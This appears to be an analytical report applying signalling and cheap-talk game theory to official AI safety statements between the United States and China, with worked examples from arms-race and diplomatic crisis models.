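# Cheap talk and signalling in AI diplomacy: when official safety statements carry information

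## The question and the basic ideas

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence also make public statements about keeping it safe. China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Officials in the United States, China's main rival in the technology, then had to decide what, if anything, they could learn about China from this statement.

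A government that meant to race ahead and hoped everyone else would slow down could say those words just as easily as one that meant to hold its own laboratories back. American officials talk about safe AI too, and their Chinese listeners have the same problem. Signalling theory, the part of game theory that deals with messages between parties who know different things, addresses how far such statements should change a rival's beliefs.

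### Senders, receivers and types

The basic model has two players. The sender knows something the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver sees the message and then acts. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) calls the sender's private knowledge its "type". In AI diplomacy, the sender is the government that makes a statement, and the receiver is the government that must decide what to believe. The sender's type is whatever the receiver cannot see about it, above all whether it would keep to mutual restraint or exploit it. Here, a government is sincere if it would hold back as long as its rival did, and insincere if it would take advantage of the rival's restraint.

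Both governments' types are hard to observe, China's more so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the politics of AI regulation, notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules. For the United States, they can also read open hearings, but a Chinese official cannot learn from a hearing transcript what a future president would do with a decisive lead.

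Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe cheap talk as messages that are costless, non-binding and impossible to verify. Xi's sentence fits this description because it cost nothing to say, bound China to no particular act, and could not have been checked by anyone in the hall. Cheap talk can still be true, and it can still have effects because people act on what they hear. If speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, a speaker who misleads the listener may well end up worse off.

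A costly signal is a statement or act that requires a sacrifice, now or later, which some types of government are less willing to make than others. A sacrifice that every type would readily make reveals no more than a gesture that requires none. Reassurance means convincing a rival that one will not exploit its restraint. According to Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, reassurance requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

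Types pool when they all send the same message, and the receiver then learns nothing from it. They separate when each type sends a different message, which lets the receiver infer the type from the message. Sobel notes that there are also intermediate cases, in which some types share a message and others do not. Official statements on AI safety are probably intermediate cases, and the practical question is how close they come to pooling.

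### What a statement can report

When officials talk about AI safety, they may state a belief about danger ("advanced AI could escape human control"), declare an intention ("we will not build systems of this kind"), or make an offer conditional on what others do ("we will stop if you stop"). They mix these, often within one paragraph. A listener has to distinguish them, because a government can be honest about one and reveal nothing about the others.

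Even if a receiver establishes that the sender truly fears the technology, the sender may not hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes an American government on the brink of building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that its own system would escape control and threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers an equally bad outcome. Given those estimates, a government concerned with its own survival would build ASI. Its officials could give sincere, frightened speeches about loss of control while the government kept building.

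Farrell and Rabin distinguish talk about private information from talk about plans. For plans, they add a test of whether the speaker would have a reason to carry out the plan if she thought the listener believed it. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to passes easily, since she wants company and the friend will now be there. A government that announces a pause in AI development may fail the test, because once its rival believes the announcement and pauses too, the government could break its word and take the lead.

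Conditional offers look safer for everyone because the sender need not move alone, but the sender may not intend to keep its side. Farrell and Rabin discuss a commercial version, in which one firm tells a competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms will meet repeatedly, both may benefit from keeping the bargain. But the firm making the offer would like its rival to cut output even if it doesn't plan to do the same, since it would profit for at least one round before the rival noticed. An offer to pause AI development if others pause has the same weakness. Unlike a bare statement of belief, however, it lets the receiver accept and ask for terms, and the receiver learns something if the sender refuses to discuss them.

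Xi's sentence is hard to classify. It begins "We should" and addresses all countries, so it recommends a policy without saying what China will do or forgo. It also implies a belief that humans could lose control of AI, but the word "control" is ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), observes that in Chinese AI policy it may refer to political control, to cybersecurity, or to a preference for domestic technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, nonetheless puts the line near the top of a memo called *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Whether the line is a promising signal depends on whether a less well-meaning Chinese government would have said the same thing on that occasion.

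### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure for that comparison is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sincere sender would make the statement divided by the probability that an insincere sender would make it. A ratio of 1 means the statement carries no information. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the statement should raise the receiver's confidence in the sender's sincerity, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

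The rule for using the ratio is short:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the receiver gives before hearing anything. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, explains Bayes' rule to intelligence analysts in these terms. A companion piece, *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, applies the rule to warnings of attack, where the analyst weighs the chance that a foreign power is about to strike against the chance that it is not. The receiver in Sobel's signalling model also updates by Bayes' rule.

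Suppose, using invented numbers, that a receiver thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival government is sincere, meaning that it would keep to restraint. The rival then calls for safe and controllable AI, as 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would. Out of 100 governments, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 56 of the 70 insincere ones would make this statement. Sincere governments therefore make 27 of the 83 statements, so the receiver's belief that the rival is sincere should rise from 30% to about 33%.

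Now suppose the rival takes a more demanding step, such as letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. If 60% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would do this, then 18 of the 30 sincere governments and 7 of the 70 insincere ones take the step. The estimated probability that the rival is sincere rises to 18 in 25, or 72%.

| What the receiver sees | Sincere governments (of 30) | Insincere governments (of 70) | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
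|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 27 | 56 | 1.125 | 33% |
| Stays silent | 3 | 14 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Takes the costlier step | 18 | 7 | 6 | 72% |
| Declines the step | 12 | 63 | 0.44 | 16% |

The statement is weak evidence of sincerity because nearly all governments make it, whether sincere or not. Accepting inspectors is much stronger evidence, even though four in ten sincere governments refuse, because insincere governments rarely accept. If 40% of the insincere ones accepted, perhaps because they could hide the work elsewhere, accepting inspectors would raise an observer's confidence that a government is sincere only to 39%.

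Silence changes the receiver's estimate more than speech does, lowering it from 30% to 18%. This is one reason to expect insincere governments to keep talking about safety, since they would lose more by staying silent than they gain by speaking. They may also be addressing other audiences. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the DigiChina forum that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more incentive to show foreign audiences that they share concerns about safety, particularly in markets where adoption matters. A government looking for customers has a motive to make the statement whether or not it is sincere, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

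Repeating such a speech adds little evidence, because a government that has given it once will give it again next year, sincere or not. The second speech therefore has a likelihood ratio very near 1, and the tenth has a ratio nearer still. A receiver who mistakenly treated ten such speeches as independent evidence would raise their estimate from 30% to 58%.

The receiver's initial belief also matters. A receiver who starts at 5% instead of 30% reaches only 24% after the costlier step. Two officials can therefore watch the same inspection, agree on how informative it was, and still disagree about whether to trust the other side.

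Nobody knows the true percentages for real governments, because there is no sample of sincere and insincere great powers to count. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes analysts' use of the method on real cases. They found many limitations and had reservations about where it applies, and their most complex study, on the Middle East, gave the least satisfying results. The main benefit of the arithmetic is probably that an analyst who calls a statement encouraging must also estimate how often an insincere government would have made it.

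### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether trusting the sender changes what the receiver does depends on what each side wants, and two simple games describe the main possibilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In the stag hunt, sometimes called a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint and prefers to race if it expects a race. The payoffs below are Farrell and Rabin's, but their examples concern effort at work and two hunters, and this report has relabelled them for AI.

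| Outcome | Payoff to you, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to you, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 9 |
| You hold back, rival races | 5 | 0 |
| You race, rival holds back | 8 | 8 |
| Both race | 6 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is useless even if the listener believes it. A listener who expects the sender to hold back gets 8 from racing and 7 from restraint, so it races. The sender faces the same payoffs, so it has no reason to keep the promise.

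In the stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back, and the payoffs set the threshold. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 9p on average and racing is worth 8p + 7(1 − p). Holding back is the better choice only when p is at least 7/8, or 87.5%. The invented receiver above, at 72% after an inspection, would still race. If mutual restraint were worth 20 instead of 9, the threshold would fall to about 37%. The inspection would then be enough, but the speech, which leaves the receiver at 33%, would fall just short. Katzke and Futerman rely on this effect when they argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, and mutual restraint so much better, that states could cooperate with verification that is far from perfect.

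Talk may therefore help in the stag hunt, but it is not guaranteed to. A government that secretly plans to race still prefers that its rival hold back (a payoff of 8 rather than 7), so it too will promise restraint. Farrell and Rabin report that the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from this that talk achieves nothing here. They acknowledge that the argument is strong but suspect he is wrong in practice.

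Which game best describes the AI contest may depend on how bad each government thinks losing control would be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives the pessimistic answer in its title, while Katzke and Futerman call the contest a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. It measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little doubt that the technology can be built, the model's formulas imply that both sides race when this multiple is below roughly 1.6, and promises cannot help. Between roughly 1.6 and 8.9, the contest is a stag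 hunt. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does, so promises are unnecessary. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Statements of belief about danger therefore matter more than they seemed to, although on their own they do not reveal what a government will do. If a receiver could be confident that its rival considered loss of control five times as bad as victory is good, it would know that the rival was at least open to a mutual pause. If the figure were ten, the receiver would hardly need a promise. Roussel and colleagues treat the severity of loss of control as a single fact that both states share, and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. In real diplomacy those beliefs are part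 of the sender's type, and a government that wants its rival to slow down has a strong incentive to sound afraid.

Expectations can also lead a country to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. In a stag hunt, racing would be a sensible response if China had come to expect the United States to race, and American speeches about beating China would have helped create that expectation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both countries would be racing anyway.

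## Models of cheap talk: when free words are believed

A government that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the dangers of AI, but its warnings may still carry some information. How much depends on how far the two governments' interests diverge. Sobel and Crawford (1982) built the standard model of this problem, usually called the Crawford-Sobel model, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that research on communication between states, including models of threats between rivals, draws on this model.

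### Warnings from a biased sender

Suppose the sender has learned how dangerous some AI technology is. Call the danger t, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver does not know t. It hears the sender's message and then chooses a level of caution, a. The receiver wants its caution to match the danger, while the sender wants the receiver to be more cautious than that by an amount b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal:

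receiver's loss = (a − t)²

sender's loss = (a − t − b)²

In AI diplomacy, b is how much more a rival wants the receiver to slow down than is best for the receiver. Both sides know b. If the danger is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the receiver's ideal level of caution is 0.5, but the rival wants it to choose 0.6.

The receiver cannot rely on an exact report when there is this conflict. If the receiver believed the sender's number, the sender would add b to it. If the receiver then subtracted b, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise talk. If the receiver responds to only a few coarse messages, any exaggeration available to the sender may be larger than it wants.

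Take two messages, "low" and "high", with the sender switching from one to the other at a cut-off x. A receiver that hears "low" knows the danger is between 0 and x, so its best response is the midpoint, x/2. A receiver that hears "high" chooses (1 + x)/2. A sender who observes a danger of exactly x must be indifferent between the messages, since otherwise senders just across the line would switch too. With squared losses, it is indifferent when its ideal, x + b, lies halfway between the two responses:

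x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the receiver chooses caution of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who observes a danger of 0.25 would like caution of 0.35. "High" would overshoot that by 0.30 and "low" falls short by only 0.20, so the sender truthfully says "low". At a danger of 0.35 it says "high", and the receiver is almost twice as cautious as the danger warrants, although 0.65 is still its best choice given only what it has heard.

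Adding a third message does not work at this level of bias. The same indifference condition applies at every boundary, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals would have lengths L, L + 4b and L + 8b, which can add up to 1 only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. As b rises, the two-message cut-off falls, reaching zero at b = 0.25. From there on, only "babbling" remains, in which the sender's words bear no relation to what it knows and the receiver ignores them.

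| Sender's bias, b | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Receiver's average loss, relative to no talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The intervals are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. At b = 0.1, "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. So when a rival wants the receiver to slow down, its reassurances are more informative than its warnings. The pattern reverses for a sender that wants the receiver to be less cautious, such as a government hoping to sell its AI models abroad. A receiver therefore needs to know the direction of the sender's bias to tell which statements are more informative.

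The sender gains nothing on average from its bias. The receiver allows for the exaggeration, so the receiver's caution averages 0.5 with or without talk, and the lost precision hurts both sides. Sobel reports that in the leading examples both players expect to do better when the equilibrium has more messages. A government with a small bias would therefore be better off if it could commit to reporting honestly, which cheap talk by definition does not allow.

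All of this assumes that the sender would dislike too much caution in the receiver, but strategic rivals may not. If a government wants its competitor to stop work on AI whatever the danger, it will say whatever makes the competitor stop, regardless of what it knows about the danger. Sobel's example is a job market in which applicants of every ability want the highest wage, so an employer learns nothing from their claims about themselves. A rival can therefore have the partial credibility shown in the table only if it would, at some point, want the receiver to go faster. The receiver must also know b, which governments have to guess.

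A sender that cannot credibly say how large a danger is may still be able to credibly rank two dangers. Sobel describes such a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, which holds when the sender's preferences add up across issues and the issues are alike in their prior uncertainty. A government that wants its rival to be more careful about everything might be believed when it says that loss of control is a bigger danger than disinformation. A second informed sender can also help. If both senders' biases are small enough, the receiver can respond to conflicting reports in a way that makes honesty each sender's best choice.

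Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which statements carry no information and listeners ignore them. This is true even between governments with identical interests, because a sender has no reason to choose its words carefully if nobody listens. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when interests match, because people who share a language start from a statement's literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

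### Promises of restraint

A promise adds a difficulty, because the speaker still controls whether it comes true. In 1990 Robert Aumann argued against believing such promises, using the stag hunt payoffs already given. Each side gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker would have a reason to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the stag hunt, "I will hold back" is self-committing because a speaker whose partner believes it and holds back gets 9 by holding back too and 8 by racing. It is not self-signalling, because a speaker who means to race also gains from being trusted. Both kinds of speaker therefore make the same promise, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

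Joseph Farrell disagreed with Aumann's conclusion that such talk achieves nothing. His reply depends partly on whether the speaker decides before or after talking. In Aumann's argument, the speaker has already decided to race and then says whatever helps it. If the speaker instead talks first and expects to be believed, it does best by keeping its word. It would race only if it thought the chance of the listener holding back was below 7/8, so the danger is a speaker that doubts its promise was believed. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, reports that Farrell and Matthew Rabin each analysed such games with plausible restrictions on how people use language, and argued that talk may bring both players to the better outcome.

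Crawford also describes level-k thinking, a less demanding account of how people reason. Players begin with a naive guess about the other side and reason a few steps from there. Without communication, the naive guess is that the rival is equally likely to hold back or race. Holding back is then worth 4.5 on average and racing 7.5, so everyone races. With communication, Crawford starts instead from a speaker who tells the truth. A listener who reasons from there holds back on hearing the promise, and a speaker who foresees this holds back as well. But listeners who start from the literal meaning can also be deceived. In these models, words can influence a listener even when the two sides' interests are opposed and standard theory predicts that the listener will ignore them.

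Laboratory evidence is mixed, though Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found support for Aumann's view that such agreements are fragile. Large AI programmes probably also fit Aumann's order of events better than Farrell's. Governments and companies commit money to chips and data centres long before a minister makes a speech about restraint, so at least part of the decision comes before the speech.

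Changing the payoffs could make the promise self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin note that a firm's invitation to fix prices would be self-signalling if a cheat ended up worse off than if the firms had never colluded. The same is true of an offer to pause AI development. In the stag hunt, the payoff of 8 for racing against a restrained rival would have to fall below 7. That could happen if the rival's retaliation hurt the cheat more than the head start helped it.

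### How fear of a few spreads to everyone

Aumann's players know each other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead models two governments that each know their own cost of building a new weapon but not their rival's. Both governments talk, and each decides once whether to build. If neither builds, both score 0. A government that builds incurs its cost c, and gains µ if its rival has not built. A government that does not build while its rival does loses d. The cost can include money, conscience and political priorities, and for AI it could include a leader's fear of the system itself.

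If p is the chance that the rival builds, a government builds when

c < (1 − p)µ + pd

A government whose cost is below µ, called a committed armer, builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Every other type would prefer that neither side build, but would build if it were sure its rival would.

An example with invented numbers shows how fear spreads. Let d be 100, let costs be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80, and let µ be 0.08. Only one government in a thousand is then a committed armer. But a government with a cost just above 0.08 builds too, because it will not accept even that small chance of losing 100. The share that builds is now 0.22%, which frightens governments with slightly higher costs into building, and the share rises to 0.38%. After ten rounds of this reasoning the share is 4%, after twenty it is 42%, and after twenty-four every government builds.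 Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the only equilibrium, although 99.9% of governments would rather that neither side had built.

The spiral depends on how costs are distributed. It reaches everyone if, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c is at least c/d, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. It stops if low-cost governments are rare enough. Making one side's cost public may also be enough to stop it. With the numbers above, a government whose known cost exceeded about 0.18 could safely hold back, and every rival except a committed armer could hold back in response.

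Few leaders would reason through twenty-four rounds, and Crawford reports that most experimental subjects take between one and three steps. But even with fewer steps, most governments would still build. A government that treats its rival's choice as a coin toss will build if its cost is below about 50, and 63% of governments fall in that range.

### Hawks, doves and impostors

Suppose each government makes a free public statement before it decides whether to build. Baliga and Sjöström show that if tougher types say "Hawk" and milder types say "Dove", an arms race is certain. A government that admitted to being tough would frighten its rival into building, so tough types would rather say "Dove", unless "Dove" were equally useless at preventing a race.

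Another arrangement does work, with governments divided into three groups by their cost of arming. The very tough, who include the committed armers, have the lowest costs and say "Dove". The fairly tough have higher costs and say "Hawk". Normal governments have the highest costs and also say "Dove".

| | Rival very tough ("Dove") | Rival fairly tough ("Hawk") | Rival normal ("Dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
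| Very tough ("Dove") | Both build | Both build | Only the very tough side builds |
| Fairly tough ("Hawk") | Both build | Neither builds | Both build |
| Normal ("Dove") | Only the rival builds | Both build | Neither builds |

Every type wants its rival to hold back, so Aumann's objection applies here too. But the types differ in how much they also want to know what the rival will do. A very tough government will build anyway, so it picks the message most likely to leave its rival unarmed. A normal government says "Dove" because "Hawk" would draw it into more races. A fairly tough government most wants to match its rival's action, and saying "Hawk" guarantees a match. Both sides then hold back if the rival also says "Hawk", and both build if the rival says "Dove".

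With the invented numbers, the model's equations imply that about 93% of governments are normal, just under 6% are very tough and under 2% are fairly tough. Both sides hold back in 86% of meetings, and both build in about 4%. In the remaining 10%, a very tough government builds alone against a normal one that trusted it. Without talk, both sides build every time. As governments committed to arming become rarer still, the chance of an arms race falls towards zero.

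Talk does this by removing a few borderline governments from the pool of doves. The normal government with the lowest cost, about 5.82, would face a 7.3% chance of an armed rival if every government with a lower cost were going to build, and it would then build as well. Once the fairly tough governments have identified themselves, the chance that a dove will build is 5.7%. That is just low enough for this government to hold back, so fear doesn't lead governments with higher costs to build either.

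By the likelihood ratio, however, "Dove" is worthless as evidence of sincerity. Every committed armer says it, and so do about 98% of other governments, so the ratio is slightly below 1. "Hawk" proves that the speaker is not a committed armer. An analyst who scored each statement only by how well it separated sincere from insincere governments would miss the effect of talk in this model, but would be right that a government saying "Dove" may be a committed armer. Baliga and Sjöström argue that no form of cheap talk can prevent this, because any equilibrium that sometimes avoids a race must leave some peaceful governments open to exploitation.

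Baliga and Sjöström match the three strategies to historical cases. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a pause in British and German battleship building for 1913, but the proposal failed when Germany took a hawkish line. Adolf Hitler was an insincere dove when Germany agreed in 1935 to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since Baliga and Sjöström chose them to fit.

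The model's result on talk applies to AI only if the gain from building alone is small. Baliga and Sjöström say their results are irrelevant to decisions about starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage, because the game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects advanced AI to give it a decisive lead is in much the same position. The two sides must also read the messages in the same way. The same game has another equilibrium that produces mutual restraint only about half the time, and a babbling equilibrium in which everyone builds. The assumption that every government would build if it were sure its rival was building is probably too pessimistic for AI. A government that was afraid enough of losing control of its own system would hold back regardless, and enough such governments could break the chain without any talk.

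### When each side may misread the situation

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a much bleaker result by changing what the governments are unsure about. Their two countries face the same situation, which is either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on whether military technology favours defence or attack. For AI, the equivalent might be whether anyone can gain a decisive lead. Each country gets its own reading of the situation, and the two readings may differ slightly. A high reading points to a stag hunt, while a country with a low enough reading is certain that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it races.

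Suppose each country thinks its rival's reading is within one unit of its own and is equally likely to be higher or lower. With Aumann's payoffs, a country will hold back only if it is at least 87.5% confident that its rival will too. If countries held back at some readings, there would be a lowest such reading. A country with that reading would think there was an even chance that its rival's reading was lower, in which case the rival would race. It would therefore be at most 50% confident of its rival's restraint, so it would race too. This is a contradiction, so both countries race however favourable their readings are.

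A country with a reading of 10.5 is certain that the game is a stag hunt, certain that its rival is certain of this, and so on through ten layers of beliefs about beliefs. It still races because that certainty eventually fails at a higher layer. Theorists call this higher-order uncertainty. Acharya and Ramsay treat the endless chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them, rather than taking it literally.

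They then let the countries talk, and prove three results. When readings move in whole steps, no form of talk produces cooperation. When readings are continuous, talk fails if only one country speaks, even if it can choose from any finite number of messages. It also fails if both countries speak with two messages each and the confidence each country needs to cooperate is above 87.5%. Aumann's payoffs require exactly 87.5%, so this last proof does not cover them. They could not prove that talk always fails, and leave open whether some richer exchange would work.

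The obstacle is clearest in the whole-step version. There is a lowest reading at which a country would hold back after hearing the right message. A rival with a reading one step lower will race, but it gains if the other side holds back, so it sends the right message too. The message therefore does not screen out the rival that the listener has most reason to fear.

### Which assumptions matter

Acharya and Ramsay attribute the success of talk in Baliga and Sjöström's model, and its failure in their own, to the source of the uncertainty. Both models allow a racer to gain from its rival's restraint, so that assumption cannot explain the difference. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government has its own private cost, unrelated to its rival's. Some governments care more than others about avoiding a mismatch, which gives them a reason to send different messages. In Acharya and Ramsay's model,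 the countries have different readings of one shared fact, and a slightly worse reading doesn't give a country a distinct interest in sending a different message.

The bleak result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that a country that races prefers its rival to show restraint, which is also why a promise of restraint is not self-signalling. Acharya and Ramsay give an example without this assumption in which one country's statement is enough to restore cooperation, though they find it hard to imagine real states with such preferences. The second is that racing is the safer choice for a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. If mutual restraint is valuable enough, for example worth 20 instead of 9, a country can hold back with less than 50% confidence that its rival will do the same, and cooperation becomes possible even without talk. Governments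 that believed an AI race could be catastrophic for both sides might therefore be able to cooperate, but each would need to know that the other believed it.

AI diplomacy involves both kinds of uncertainty. Washington and Beijing cannot see how much the other's leaders fear losing control of AI or what they would sacrifice to avoid it, and cheap talk might help each side learn this about the other. They also have separate, imperfect assessments of how close anyone is to a decisive lead. For that uncertainty, these models suggest that a joint technical assessment, whose results each government knew the other had seen, could help more than an exchange of assurances.

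## Models of diplomacy between rivals: reputation, risk and audience

Most formal work on diplomacy between adversaries deals with threats. One state says it will fight unless it gets its way, and the other must decide whether to believe it. Promises of restraint on AI pose a similar problem. The literature starts from a negative result by the political scientist James Fearon, which later authors overturned by dropping one or another of his assumptions.

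### Why every state claims to be tough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon models a dispute in which state A makes a single demand and state B either gives in or fights. A does not know how much a war would cost B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 points are at stake, each side has an even chance of winning a war, war would cost A 10 points, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. B expects 50 points minus its cost from fighting, so it fights if A's demand would leave it with less. A does best by demanding 65 points, which leaves B with 35. B then fights if its cost is below 15, so the risk of war is 37.5%.

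Suppose B can first announce whether it is "tough" (a cost below 15) or "mild". If A could believe the announcement, it would demand only 52.5 from a tough B and 65 from a mild one, and the risk of war would fall to about 6%. But a mild B would then gain 12.5 points by calling itself tough. Every B therefore says "tough", so A learns nothing and demands 65 again, and the risk of war returns to 37.5%.

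Fearon proves a general version of this. However many messages B can choose from, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. B's words may shift A's beliefs, but never by enough to change A's demand. The proof leaves out equilibria in which A picks its demand at random, though he suspects the result holds there too. On Fearon's account, German leaders in 1914 could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but would have had little reason to trust the answer.

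### A reputation worth keeping

In Fearon's model, states meet only once, but he acknowledges that the result may change if they face similar disputes repeatedly. The political scientist Anne Sartori built a theory on that exception. In her theory, if a state makes a threat, meets resistance and backs down, others conclude that it was bluffing and ignore what it says for a time. During that time it cannot get its way with words, even on matters it would fight for. A state therefore has a reason to give way in small disputes instead of bluffing, so that it is believed in large ones.

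The strength of that reason depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose a bluff works six times in ten and is worth 10 points when it does. Bluffing then gains an average of 6 points per attempt before any penalty, so honesty is the better choice only if a caught bluffer loses more than 15 points. If being believed is worth 3 points a year, other states would have to ignore the bluffer for more than five years to impose that loss.

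Trager recounts one of Sartori's examples, in which President Lyndon Johnson in 1968 distinguished America's interests in Berlin from those in Czechoslovakia. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have made American commitments to Berlin less believable.

Sartori's example of a true warning that failed comes from the Korean War. In early October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington discounted the warning and sent its troops across, and Chinese forces entered the war later that month. Sartori argues that China had lost its credibility by threatening to take Taiwan by force and then holding back after President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

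The explanation fits the order of events, but American officials also distrusted the ambassador who carried the message, and that alone might have led them to dismiss it. The case also shows that a state can gain a reputation for bluffing without having lied, since China's leaders may have fully intended to invade Taiwan until the fleet arrived. Scholars disagree about how much past bluffs matter to governments, which is a question for archival research.

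### Threats that risk the whole relationship

Governments have sometimes believed private messages even when the sender had little reputation at stake. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that the reply was secret and too vague to stake much of a reputation on, yet from then on Russia took the prospect of German support for Austria into account.

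Trager drops the assumption that a threatened state can only give in or stand firm. It can also arm, look for new allies or strike first. Bismarck, the German chancellor, worried that even a veiled threat would push Russia towards an alliance with France. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have run that risk, so the reply gave Russia evidence that Germany cared a good deal. Making the threat used up no resources, but the way Russia might react if it believed the threat deterred bluffing.

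In Trager's worked example, the target of a threat initially sees a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. By the measure used earlier in this report, the threat has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The threatener is probably still bluffing, but the target backs down 66% of the time after a threat and never without one.

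The mechanism works only if a threat carries a moderate risk of provoking the target. If the target is unlikely to react, everyone threatens and threats stop being informative. If the target is very likely to prepare for war, a state that really intends to fight prefers to stay silent and attack by surprise. Trager illustrates this with Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, where a warning would most likely have led Iraq to strengthen its air defences rather than halt construction.

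### Giving up one claim to make another believable

In Fearon's model, the two sides also dispute only one issue. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager treats admitting that one issue matters less as a source of credibility on another. At their Vienna meeting in 1961, for example, President John F. Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they were not then talking about Laos, to convince him that America would not give way on Berlin.

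His example has two issues, each with a 60% chance of being important enough for the sender to fight over. The sender gets 50 points from peace with everything it wants and 20 from war. Losing an important issue lowers its payoff by 35 points, and losing an unimportant one lowers it by 5. If the sender says that only the first issue matters, the target concedes that one and keeps the other. If it says that both matter, the target concedes both 64% of the time and nothing otherwise. These numbers give the following average payoffs.

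| What the sender would fight over | Says "only the first" | Says "both" |
|---|---|---|
| First issue only | 45 | 39.2 |
| Both issues | 20 | 39.2 |
| Neither issue | 45 | 46.4 |

A sender that cares only about the first issue does best by saying so, since claiming that both matter would risk a war over the second, which is minor to it. No other sender says this, so the target's belief that the sender would fight over the first issue rises from 60% to certainty. The claim that both matter is less reliable, because a sender that would fight over neither also makes it, but it still raises the target's estimate that the sender would fight over both from 36% to 69%.

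A state can also convey resolve by how much it demands on a single issue. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which was too short for the Iraqi army to take its equipment. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that Iraq could infer from this that the shorter timetable mattered a great deal to Washington, because otherwise it would have made no sense to pass up a compromise that Iraq was much more likely to accept.

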